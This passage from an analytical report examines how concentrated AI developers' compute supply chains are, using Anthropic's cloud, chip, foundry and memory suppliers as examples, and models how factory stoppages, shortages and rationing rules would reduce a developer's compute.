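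Failures are often related, however. If the correlation between any two suppliers' failures is *ρ*, the formula becomes

variance of the share lost = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*)]

When *ρ* is 1, all the suppliers fail together, so the bracket equals 1 and using three clouds is no safer than using one. This is nearly the case for clouds whose chips come from the same factory if that factory stops production.

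### How the unit and the period change the answer

Sean calculates that the three minimums cover only about 31% of Anthropic's commitments. They also leave out SpaceX, which the table below adds in two ways. The table excludes the chips Anthropic plans to lease for its own data-centre programme.

| Amounts used | Largest supplier | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract totals, three clouds | Google, 44% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
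| Yearly averages, three clouds | Google, 48% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Contract totals, with SpaceX's ceiling | Google, 31% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Yearly rates, with SpaceX at full delivery | SpaceX, 52% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| The same yearly rates, if SpaceX charges twice as much per unit of compute | SpaceX, 35% | 0.28 | 3.6 |

Including SpaceX makes Anthropic look more diversified by the equivalent of one more supplier when contracts are measured by total value, but it makes almost no difference when they are measured by yearly rate, because SpaceX then outweighs the other three suppliers combined. Both rows use the same contracts, but SpaceX's money is spread over about three years and Amazon's over ten. The last of the five rows is the closest to a share of compute, but it depends on a guess about price.

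Ranking Anthropic's suppliers by gigawatts gives yet another order. Anthropic's funding announcement, republished by GIC, lists up to five gigawatts from Amazon and the same amount from Google and Broadcom, and calls Amazon's cloud Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner". InterCapital lists about 3.5 gigawatts for Google and Broadcom, which would put Amazon first. Anthropic's largest supplier is therefore Google, SpaceX or Amazon, depending on the unit.

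The ranking also changes with the date. When SpaceX first disclosed the agreement in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At $15 billion a year, SpaceX would have ranked second, behind Google's current average of $16.5 billion. By late October, further deals had raised the monthly rate at full delivery to $3.1 billion. Only Amazon's minimum runs beyond 2033, so an index calculated from these contracts for 2034 would be exactly 1, but only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed its other contracts for that year.

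The shares should therefore come from the same period as the disruption, but sometimes the analyst knows only one of them. About 51% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-term commitments. If all of that went to one provider, as seems likely, the provider's share *s* was 0.51, and the index must lie between two limits:

*s*² < *H* ≤ *s*² + (1 − *s*)²

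The lower limit, 0.26, applies if many tiny suppliers shared the rest of the spending, and the upper limit, 0.50, applies if a single supplier received all of it. So Anthropic's effective number of suppliers that quarter, measured by spending, was between 2.0 and 3.9. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on guesses about the other contracts.

Omitting a small supplier distorts the index less than omitting a large one. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name. Adding a missing supplier with share *x* of the corrected total changes the index from *H* to (1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*². Adding Akamai to the three clouds gives it a 4% share and raises the effective number of suppliers from 2.6 to 2.9.

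### Looking through the clouds to the factories

Clouds buy their chips from designers, who buy them from foundries, so the analyst can carry the shares up the chain. A factory's share of a developer's compute is the sum, over every cloud and every type of chip, of three shares multiplied together:

factory's share = Σ (cloud share × chip share × factory share)

The cloud share is the fraction of a developer's compute that comes from a given cloud. The chip share is the fraction of that cloud's compute that runs on a given chip, and the factory share is the fraction of that chip's production that comes from a given factory.

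A hypothetical developer gets 60% of its compute from cloud A and 40% from cloud B. Half of cloud A's compute runs on Nvidia chips, all made by TSMC. The other half runs on A's own chips, 80% of them made by TSMC and 20% by Samsung. Cloud B uses only its own chips, half made by TSMC and half by Samsung.

TSMC's share = (0.6 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 1 × 0.5) = 0.74

Samsung makes the other 26%. The effective number of suppliers is 1.9 among the clouds and 1.6 among the foundries.

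For Anthropic, most of the chip shares are public or easy to guess. Amazon supplies Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips and Google supplies TPUs, according to InterCapital. SpaceX's capacity uses Nvidia chips, according to Zinner. Microsoft and Anthropic described their agreement in November 2025 as capacity on Nvidia systems. Treating each cloud as the source of one chip type is a simplification, since Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia GPUs. AMD gets no share here because Anthropic's commitment to AMD still depends on terms such as price and financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

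TSMC makes the processors in all of these chips, including AMD's, so every factory share is 1 or very near it. The table uses the yearly rates, with SpaceX at full delivery, and uses payments as a proxy for compute.

| Supplier level | Share of Anthropic's compute | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | SpaceX 52%, Google 23%, Amazon 15%, Microsoft 9% | 2.8 |
| Chip designer | Nvidia 61%, Google 23%, Amazon 15% | 2.2 |
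| Foundry | TSMC, about 100% | 1.0 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 25%, Micron 25% (assumed) | 2.7 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML 100% | 1.0 |

SpaceX's and Microsoft's shares combine under Nvidia at the second level, and all shares combine under TSMC at the third. When two suppliers depend on the same one, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.52 × 0.09, or about 0.1. The calculation is most reliable at the foundry level, where dependence is greatest, because uncertainty about SpaceX's prices doesn't affect that level's result. If every chip comes from TSMC, TSMC's share is 100% whatever weights the clouds have.

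The evidence for the memory row is much weaker, because the equal split between Samsung and Micron is an assumption and nobody outside the companies knows whose memory is in which developer's chips. An analyst therefore has to apply market-wide shares to every chip, which would hide a developer's reliance on one memory maker for all its accelerators.

An accelerator needs both a processor and memory, so a good score at one level can't make up for a bad one at another. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, recognise this for the industry's broad inputs. Their vulnerability score multiplies compute, energy, data, talent and capital together, so that the lack of any one drives the score to its maximum. Within compute, however, they take a weighted average of three terms:

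compute score = *w*₁√*H*(foundries) + *w*₂ × Taiwan's share of advanced capacity + *w*₃√*H*(accelerator designers)

When one firm dominates, the square root of the index is close to that firm's share. TSMC has 70% of leading-edge fabrication, Taiwan has 92% of advanced capacity and Nvidia has 86% of accelerators, which gives a compute score of 0.85 out of 1 in the paper. Averaging these figures seems wrong, because if ten equal designers replaced Nvidia and all used TSMC, the score would fall sharply, but a halt at TSMC would remove just as much compute as before.

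Concentration can be measured by company or by location. TSMC's 92% share measures exposure to a shutdown of the whole company. An earthquake or blockade would hit its factories in Taiwan and spare the one in Arizona, so measuring exposure to those events requires each factory's share. Public data rarely show which chips come from which site, so analysts use old figures instead. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group published the same 92% figure in 2021 as an estimate for 2019, before the Arizona factory had made any chips.

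### Maps made from news reports

Filings contain a good deal of information about Anthropic but little about most other companies. Another approach is to collect every reported supply relationship and analyse the resulting network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to do this.

The researchers began with 36 model providers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Nvidia. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for the provider's name with words such as "partnership" or "investment" and downloaded the pages it could reach, more than 13,000 in all. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each document twice and listed the pairs of organisations it found, with the type, direction and status of their relationship. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared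 fewer than three times, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

To check the extraction, the researchers drew 50 relationships at random and compared five details of each with the source. Forty-five were right on every point. Four sources could no longer be checked, and in the last case the model had labelled an established relationship as proposed. One error in 46 is a good result, but with so small a sample the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%. The check also covered only relationships the model had found, so it doesn't show how many the model missed or how many never appeared in any document.

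Cen and colleagues then calculated concentration, defining each company's share as its fraction of all reported relationships. They counted links between the same two companies once per month for each type of relationship.

| Part of the network | Companies | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |

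Compute and hardware is the most concentrated of the slices examined, but its effective number of 18.4 is still far above the 1.0 for foundries in the previous table. One reason is that the slice pools every level of the chain. If four levels each had a monopolist, and all four monopolists had the same number of links, the pooled index would be 0.25 and the effective number 4, even though customers had no choice at any level. The slice also mixes buyers with sellers.

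A second reason is that the links don't measure the size of a deal. Anthropic's arrangement with Google appears in 44 months of the data and includes a supply relationship in 34 of them. Anthropic made its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026, so SpaceX can appear as its supplier in six months at most. Counting months makes Google more than five times as important to Anthropic as SpaceX, yet at full delivery Anthropic will pay SpaceX over twice as much per year. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their links count relationships and that weighting them by revenue would probably show higher concentration.

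Their finding that concentration is rising should also be treated with caution. It rests partly on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all companies have equal shares and 1 when one company has everything. They report that both the Gini coefficient and the effective number have trended upward, but a rising effective number means less concentration. The two can rise together when many small companies join the market. If three equal suppliers are joined by seven with 1% each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.63, while the effective number rises from 3.0 to 3.5. A developer choosing between suppliers is slightly better off, so the effective number is the better guide to dependence.

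#### Which companies are central

Network researchers use several centrality measures to estimate a company's importance, and these can rank companies differently. Degree is the number of links a company has. Betweenness is the fraction of shortest paths between other companies that run through it. PageRank gives a high score to a company linked to others with high scores. In Cen and colleagues' data, Google ranks first on degree and betweenness, while OpenAI ranks first on PageRank. Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream. TSMC isn't in the top fifteen by degree.

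The search started from 36 names, which included all fifteen companies in that ranking but not TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML. Snowflake, a data-storage company on the starting list, comes eighth. The ranking must partly reflect which companies the researchers looked for, and they warn that the choice of starting names skews all of their rankings.

TSMC does come first on SpringRank, a measure of how far upstream a company sits. The method treats each supply link as a spring that holds supplier and customer one step apart, and finds the scores that put the least total strain on the springs:

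strain = ½ Σ (supplier's score − customer's score − 1)²

TSMC scores 1.60, followed by the chip designer Groq at 1.41 and the data-centre company Crusoe at 1.25. TSMC's rank is plausible, but Groq's and Crusoe's ranks show that the score measures position and has little to do with size. Crusoe buys accelerators from chip designers, so it should rank well below Broadcom, which scores 1.14, in the physical chain. It probably ranks higher because reporters cover Crusoe's customers more than its suppliers.

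Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints by sorting the network into clusters and counting each company's neighbours in other clusters. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such neighbours, AMD has 48, Intel has 30, and TSMC, in eighth place, has 27. These counts would be misleading as a ranking of dependence, because they put Intel above TSMC, which makes nearly all the world's AI accelerators. TSMC has few links because it sells to a small number of very large customers, which is also why it is hard to do without.

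The program searched in English, from San Francisco, and couldn't read pages behind paywalls, so the dataset probably misses many links among Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese suppliers. Company filings are also incomplete. Of 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, Cape Fear Advisors found only four that both sides named in their filings. The dataset is good for discovering that a relationship exists and finding the document that proves it, but quantities and estimates of how a failure would spread from firm to firm have to come from other sources.

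### Substitutes, spare capacity and moving work between chips

Even with perfect shares, an index can't reveal how much compute a developer would lose, because that depends on what the remaining suppliers could do instead. For the failure of one supplier with share *s*, a rough correction is

loss = *s* − min(*m* × *s*, *k*)

where *m* is the fraction of the lost work that could run elsewhere within the period and *k* is the spare capacity that other suppliers could offer, as a share of the developer's total compute. Suppose a supplier with 35% fails and half of its work can move. If the others can spare 5%, the developer loses 30%. If they can spare 20%, it loses 17.5%, and further spare capacity is useless because the rest of the work can't move. The index is the same in both cases.

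In the tight market of 2026, *k* was probably small at most levels, so the plain share *s* estimates the loss better than it would in a slack market.

For foundries, *m* is also close to zero. Pirrone and colleagues point out that Samsung's 3 nm process cannot replicate TSMC's, even though both are called 3 nm. To switch foundries, a designer would have to adapt its chip to the other process and retest it before production. Pirrone and colleagues estimate that a new foundry would cost more than $20 billion and take five years to build. Samsung's presence therefore lowers the index for foundries but gives a developer no protection within a few months.

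Software is the obstacle to moving a model between chip types. Engineers write a model in a general framework, but much of its speed comes from kernels, small programs tuned to one chip's memory and arithmetic units. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium each have their own compiler and programming tools. To move a model, engineers recompile it, rewrite the kernels that run slowly, redistribute the model across chips with different amounts of memory, and check that its outputs still match. If the work runs at 70% of its former efficiency on the new chips, it also needs more of them, so *k* shrinks by the same factor.

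Anthropic has gone further than most developers in making it easier to move work between different makers' chips. Its software for assigning work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus passages quoted by Forlini. The company presents the software as a way to cut costs and depend less on any one supplier. A developer that hasn't already made this investment can't make it during an emergency. Using several kinds of chip can also introduce errors. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some faulty answers from Claude to problems specific to its TPU servers, including one in the compiler.

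The value of *m* also depends on the type of work. User requests are independent of one another, so a developer that already serves the same model on two types of chip can redirect them quickly. A training run links thousands of chips for weeks, and moving it to another type partway through is slower and riskier. No developer publishes the share of its work that runs on more than one chip type, which would be the most useful figure for outsiders estimating *m*.

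A developer can also halt training at a cloud provider that is still running and use that capacity to serve its users. Its exposure stays the same, but the disruption affects work on its next model rather than service to customers.

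## Timing the delay from a factory stoppage to missing compute

A factory stoppage may take from three months to more than a year to reduce a developer's compute, depending on which stage of production stops. An analyst therefore needs to know how long each stage takes, from blank wafer to running server.

### How long each stage takes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components has the most recent figures for testing and packaging. The usual figure for wafer processing is older and comes from a 2021 text that EMSNow reposted from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade body. For memory, I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports a TrendForce estimate.

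| Stage | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Processing an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | SIA, in EMSNow |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | More than 26 weeks | TrendForce, in I-Connect007 |
| Testing the wafer and cutting it up | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Packaging and final testing | 6–10 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Server assembly, shipping and installation | 13–26 weeks | Epoch AI's assumption for the time from sale to operation |

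The last row is the weakest because it covers three steps with one assumption. The assumption is consistent with what Amazon's managers have said. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that they typically buy servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data centre opens. Installation is getting faster. Oracle (2026) says it cut the time from a rack's delivery to its first revenue by 60% in several months, but does not give the number of days. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that, in its largest regions, it had nearly halved the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use. Faster installation brings new compute into service sooner, but it also shortens the delay before a factory stoppage affects a developer.

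The rows don't simply add up, because memory makers and the foundry work in parallel, and packaging has to wait for whichever finishes last:

time to a finished accelerator = max(processor time, memory time) + packaging time

If work on the processor and memory starts at the same time, the finished chip takes 34 weeks, with 26 for the memory and eight for packaging. The processor alone would take 27 weeks, with 17 for wafer processing, two for testing and cutting, and eight for packaging. The 34-week total assumes that TrendForce's figure for memory ends with the finished stack. If it does, a chip designer has to start the memory about seven weeks before the wafers for both to be ready for packaging together.

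Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, which relies on unnamed industry sources, reports that fabrication and packaging together take four to six months. The table's processor stages total 21–34 weeks, so the ranges overlap at about five to six months. Culpium also reports that customers pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts, so a designer may have to order a year before delivery. TSMC accepts some rush orders at a large premium but doesn't guarantee them.

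The delay before a developer loses compute depends on what happens to work already in progress. If a foundry stops starting new wafers but finishes the rest, running compute falls short of plan after 34–60 weeks. If the whole factory freezes, the first missing wafers are those due out the next day, and the delay is 20–40 weeks. If the packaging lines freeze too, as they would in a company-wide halt at TSMC, the delay is 13–26 weeks.

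### The installed-compute equation

These delays enter an equation for installed compute:

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ − *R*ₜ + Σ *w*ⱼ × *Y*ₜ₋ⱼ

*K*ₜ is the installed compute at the start of period *t*, and *R*ₜ is the compute retired during that period. *Y*ₜ₋ⱼ is the factory output from *j* periods earlier, measured by the compute it will eventually provide. The weight *w*ⱼ is the share of output that takes *j* periods to arrive, and the weights add up to 1 if all output eventually arrives.

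Epoch AI sets such weights by assuming that a wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, 10/13 of the chips sold in that quarter use wafers from the previous quarter and 3/13 use wafers from the same one. The same calculation can estimate when a factory's output will arrive. If the delay from factory to running server is 30 weeks, 69% of a quarter's output arrives two quarters later and 31% three quarters later. A one-quarter stoppage would therefore remove 69% of one quarter's deliveries and 31% of the next quarter's.

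In a shortage, developers can offset a little of the shortfall by retiring old machines later, which lowers *R*. Meta has already extended the planned life of some older data centres because it could not buy new servers fast enough, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

### A three-month stoppage, worked through

Suppose a factory stops for three months, its chips normally take six months to become running compute, and the supplier holds one month's deliveries as spare stock. Deliveries continue for six months from chips already on their way. The spare stock covers the seventh month. The shortfall then begins, seven months after the stoppage did, and lasts for two months' deliveries. In general:

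missing deliveries = max(0, stoppage − spare stock)

start of shortfall = pipeline + spare stock

with everything in months. To turn this into exposure, take an invented developer with 1 million H100 equivalents that adds 100,000 at the start of every month, beginning with the first month of the stoppage.

| Pipeline | Spare stock | Shortfall begins after | Deliveries missing | Exposure over the first year |
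|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 3 months | 7.6% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 2 months | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 1 month | 2.0% |
| 6 months | 3 months | Never | None | 0% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 2 months | 7.6% |
| 9 months | 1 month | 10 months | 2 months | 1.5% |

A longer pipeline delays the loss without reducing it. The 1.5% in the last row is low only because the year ends soon after the shortfall begins. In the second year, exposure with one month of stock is 7.0% regardless of pipeline length. Spare stock reduces the loss, but if the supplier later rebuilds that stock, customers go without the chips it sets aside.

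A fixed stock covers less time as deliveries grow. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's quarterly additions, they will be 58% larger in six months. A stock equal to one month's deliveries today will then last only about 19 days.

### How much spare stock there is

Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $21.4 billion of inventory, according to Epoch AI. Of this, $3.8 billion was raw materials, $8.8 billion was work in process and $8.8 billion was finished goods. Work in process is already part of the pipeline, so adding it to spare stock would count it twice.

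If manufacturing costs 30% of the selling price (an assumption), Nvidia's finished goods cover about seven weeks of sales at its yearly revenue of $216 billion. Dividing inventory by revenue directly gives only two weeks, because companies record inventory at cost and revenue at the selling price. The finished goods include around 700,000 H200 chips that Nvidia probably meant for Chinese customers. Without those, they cover about five weeks, and less at January's higher rate of sales. One month is therefore a reasonable guess for Nvidia, though some of that stock must be ordinary goods awaiting shipment.

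Nvidia's stock of high-bandwidth memory would have run out sooner, in two to three weeks. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of the inventory relates to GPUs and that high-bandwidth memory makes up about half of the raw materials for them, which puts the stock at roughly $1.4 billion. Nvidia used about 69% of the world's supply in 2025, and the world market was $11.2 billion in the last quarter, so Nvidia was using about $600 million of memory a week.

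Foundries can also keep a stock of partly processed wafers, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* calls a wafer bank, and finish them when a customer needs them. This shortens the wait after a surge in orders, but it doesn't help if the factory that has to finish the wafers has stopped.

### Why recovery takes longer than the stoppage

A real factory loses more output than the three-month example suggests, because the example assumes that the factory returns to full output on the day it reopens. A factory that takes 16 weeks to process a wafer has about 16 weeks' output inside it. A power failure can ruin wafers in the middle of a step, and others spoil if they wait too long for the next one. If a tenth of the wafers in the factory are ruined, it loses 1.6 weeks of output. Engineers must then recalibrate the machines and run test wafers. Four weeks at half speed would remove another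 two weeks of output. In this hypothetical case, a 13-week stoppage removes 16.6 weeks of output.

Queues slow the restart as well. Wafers return to the same machines many times, and a backlog at one machine holds up work elsewhere. According to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, a factory can get close to its shortest possible processing time only by lowering its production rate. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of capacity in use. This factor rises from 9 at 90% of capacity to 49 at 98%.

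The same factor gives the time needed to make up lost production:

catch-up time = output lost × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where the output lost is in months of normal production. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS. Three lost months would then have taken seven months to make up. Since late 2025 the lines have run near or even above 100%, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. The formula has no finite answer at 100%, which means that the factory never catches up without new capacity.

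New chip factories take years to build. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives an average of 18–24 months, while CNAS gives two to four years, and sometimes longer, for TSMC's advanced factories. The longer figure fits accelerators better. A plant that TSMC added to its Arizona plans in 2025 should reach volume production around the end of the decade, according to Culpium. The machines for a new factory can also be late because they contain chips. SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, notes that toolmakers buy far less than 1% of the world's chips but can't add capacity without them.

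A late delivery can also become a permanent loss of compute. According to Bryant, the London company Nscale has a $44.6 billion compute contract with Anthropic and warns in its share prospectus that Anthropic may be able to end the contract without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Anthropic would still have to find the compute elsewhere.

### When finished chips are waiting for power

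These losses occur only if chips are the bottleneck. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 accelerators a month but can power only 80,000 new ones a month. After a year, 240,000 are in storage. If the factory then stops for three months, the developer installs 80,000 a month from storage and loses no compute. If the factory stops for six months, the developer runs out of stored chips after three months and falls 240,000 behind. A developer with enough power for every chip and no stock would fall 600,000 behind.

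That protection exists only if the chips have been delivered. Amazon buys a few months ahead, which suggests that the large cloud companies try to avoid storing accelerators, because they lose value as newer models appear. CNAS points out that a company expecting a power shortage will order fewer chips. The company then lacks spare chips as well as power.

A stoppage removes less compute when the delayed chips were meant to replace older ones, because the old chips stay in service. Bryant cites the research group BloombergNEF on one response to a lack of power, which is to replace older chips in existing data centres with Nvidia's latest models. If the new chips do three times as much work per watt, a stoppage that delays the replacement removes two-thirds of the compute they would have provided.

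### Chips, power or money

Whether chips are the bottleneck was in dispute throughout 2026. The argument that they are rests largely on reports from buyers and suppliers. CNAS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the bottleneck, "Right now, again, it's chips." TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. According to Stratechery, TSMC's C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that they began planning their power supply five or six years ago and that TSMC's silicon was holding them back. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that these companies would spend more if there were enough advanced logic and memory chips.

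By October, others took the opposite view. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", according to Bryant. They expected US data centres to lack about a third of the power needed for the chips sold through 2028. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reported that speakers at an industry forum that month listed power, slow construction, immature technology and funding as obstacles.

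Exposure depends heavily on which view is right. A three-month halt removes about a ninth of the chips made over 27 months, roughly the period from that forecast to the end of 2028. If a third of the chips would have had no power anyway, the United States might lose almost no compute, provided companies stored the early surplus. But it loses all three months' deliveries if CNAS is right.

Building times support part of the power argument. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 13 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first racks, according to Epoch AI. Oracle signed for its Shackelford site in August 2025 and expected to deliver capacity from the first half of 2027. Bryant cites a finding by the intelligence firm Currence that half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. At Abilene's pace, those projects would not receive chips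 until late 2027. Some announced projects are speculative, so this does not mean that half of the year's capacity is late. SemiAnalysis (2026), which tracks individual sites, rejected a widely repeated claim that half of 2026 US capacity would be delayed or cancelled.

Financing may become the limit before chips or power does. Axios' *Private credit woes could become data center difficulties* (2026) warned in March that private credit funds, major lenders to data centres, might have to slow their lending. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear among lenders in October. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia was guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to support construction by SB Energy, a data-centre developer. If SB Energy needs Nvidia's guarantee, it probably can't borrow easily on OpenAI's credit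 alone. However, Oracle said in March that more than 90% of its planned 10 gigawatts was fully funded, so not every company was having this difficulty.

Each explanation predicts different stocks and prices:

| Bottleneck | Finished chips | Data centres | Price that should rise most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Go into use on arrival | Powered space stands empty | Accelerators not yet installed |
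| Power or buildings | Pile up in storage | Every powered space is full | Rent for powered buildings without chips |
| Finance | Orders fall | Projects stall before construction | Interest on data-centre debt |

Some popular evidence doesn't show whether chips, power or buildings are in short supply. CNAS cites the rental price of Nvidia's H100, which was higher in 2026 than several years earlier. But a rented H100 comes with power and a building, so a shortage of any of the three would raise its price. Wallstreetcn's figure of nearly $350 billion in AI companies' assets not yet in use is also ambiguous, because it could include unfinished buildings as well as idle chips.

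The most useful single number would be the waiting time between a chip's sale and its first use:

waiting time = accelerators sold but not yet running ÷ accelerators sold per week

If chips wait much longer than the usual one or two quarters before they start running, that would suggest power or buildings are causing the delay. Epoch AI's estimates of running chips can't yet show a longer wait, because they assume the waiting time instead of measuring it. Counts made from outside a data centre are also uncertain. Epoch AI's record for Abilene lists all 824 megawatts as current capacity in July 2026, but Oracle said in June that it had delivered 42% of the site's total, with the rest due over later quarters. The two may define capacity differently, or Epoch AI may have counted finished buildings before their racks were in service.

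Chips look like the main bottleneck for 2026 as a whole. Late in the year, TSMC's customers were still asking for more than it could make, and a general surplus of accelerators should have reduced those requests. The case for power as the bottleneck is stronger for 2027 and 2028, and for developers whose buildings are late. In late 2025, Microsoft named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had moved from power to chips, according to CNAS. An analyst should therefore calculate the effect of a stoppage separately for each developer, using its stock of uninstalled chips and its supply of powered data-center space.

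## Working out who goes short when chips are scarce

Two developers can depend equally on a factory and still lose different amounts of compute when its output falls, because the supplier has to choose which orders to fill. To estimate one developer's loss, an analyst has to assume a rationing rule, the rule a supplier uses to divide scarce chips among its customers.

### Rules for dividing a shortage

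Suppose a foundry makes 100 units, of which one buyer takes 60 and another takes 40. Output then falls by 30. Under proportional rationing, each buyer receives the same fraction of its order:

units received = order × (supply ÷ total orders)

The buyers get 42 and 28 units, so each loses 30%. Under strict priority, the foundry serves one buyer at a time:

units received = min(order, supply left after earlier buyers)

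If the larger buyer comes first, it gets all 60 of its units, and the smaller buyer gets the remaining 10, a loss of 75%.

A foundry could also sell to the highest bidder, a rule that *Marketplace Operators Can Induce Competitive Pricing* (2025) calls intensity rationing. Who goes short then depends on how much each buyer would pay for each unit. Suppose the larger buyer would pay $60,000 each for 30 units and $30,000 each for another 30, while the smaller buyer would pay $50,000 each for 30 units and $20,000 each for another 10. If the foundry has 70 units, the first 60 go to the uses worth $50,000 or more, and the larger buyer outbids the smaller one for the last 10.

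| Rule | Larger buyer receives | Loss | Smaller buyer receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42 | 30% | 28 | 30% |
| Larger buyer first | 60 | 0% | 10 | 75% |
| Smaller buyer first | 30 | 50% | 40 | 0% |
| Random order (average) | 45 | 25% | 25 | 37.5% |
| Highest bidder | 40 | 33% | 30 | 25% |

The random rule comes from *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (Pichler and Farmer, 2021), which uses it to imitate first come, first served when nobody knows which order arrived first.

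Proportional rationing rewards buyers who exaggerate. If the smaller buyer orders 80 units when it needs 40, total orders rise to 140 and the foundry fills half of each. The smaller buyer gets all 40 units it needs, while the larger one gets only 30 of the 60 it needs. A supplier can discourage this by taking into account orders from before the shortage. *The propagation of the economic impact through supply chains* (2020), a firm-level model of a Covid lockdown, ranks customers by comparing their orders after the shock with their orders before it. Some of the rise in requests that TSMC reported in October 2026 may have been this kind of exaggeration.

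Chips often pass through several companies before reaching a developer, and a small shortage can grow at each step. Suppose a chip designer has orders for 100 accelerators but receives 90. It fills every order except one from a cloud provider, which ordered 50 and gets 40. The provider keeps the 20 it needs for itself and passes the other 20 to a developer that ordered 30. A 10% shortage at the designer has become a 33% loss for the developer. If the designer and the provider had both rationed proportionally, the developer would have lost 10%.

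### How suppliers divided chips in 2025 and 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its rationing rule, so most of the evidence comes from trade reporting, especially in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes. Supply-chain sources cited by Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, said that Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging in September 2026. This would happen if TSMC served its largest customers first, but also if it cut every order by the same proportion, because the largest customers also place the largest orders. To tell the two rules apart, an analyst would need to know what fraction of its order each customer received, which is secret.

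Other reports are evidence against strict priority. Nvidia, TSMC's largest AI customer, was short of capacity in July. If TSMC had served Nvidia in full before turning to its other AI customers, that shortage would have left them with nothing. But according to Chen, Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, gained 3 nm capacity after sending more designs for production. TSMC may still have followed strict priority if Nvidia received everything TSMC had promised it and wanted more.

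*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. Nvidia could still get more packaging than before if total capacity grows enough. For example, if capacity grew by half and Nvidia's share fell from 60% to 55%, Nvidia would get 37.5% more.

TSMC doesn't appear to sell mainly to the highest bidder either. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought it was asserting its bargaining power more openly in October. But in an auction the price rises until buyers want no more than the seller has, and TSMC's customers still wanted much more than it could make. TSMC probably comes closest to an auction when it accepts rush orders at a premium.

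Price seems to matter more in the market for rented compute. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third, partly because it spent heavily on short-term compute, according to Rijo. A developer that can pay such prices may lose little compute in a shortage. The harm is financial, so a measure of exposure based on compute alone would miss it.

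Customers at the back of TSMC's queue have some alternatives. Chen reported that by July the shortage was pushing orders to other foundries, assembly and testing firms, and factories outside Taiwan. Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies that work with TSMC were also expanding. This expansion helps more in a long shortage than in a sudden one, because new packaging lines take time to build.

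#### Capacity agreements and prepayments

A long-term capacity agreement reserves output for a customer before a shortage begins. In return, the customer usually promises to buy a minimum amount or pays part of the price in advance. The supplier can use the prepayment to build a production line, and later deducts the amount from the customer's bills.

*Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers were racing to sign long-term capacity agreements by August 2026. Design firms said that technical strength and cost were no longer enough to win business, because customers also wanted proof of sufficient capacity. This favours firms that already have good access to TSMC's capacity, since they win more customers and can then reserve still more.

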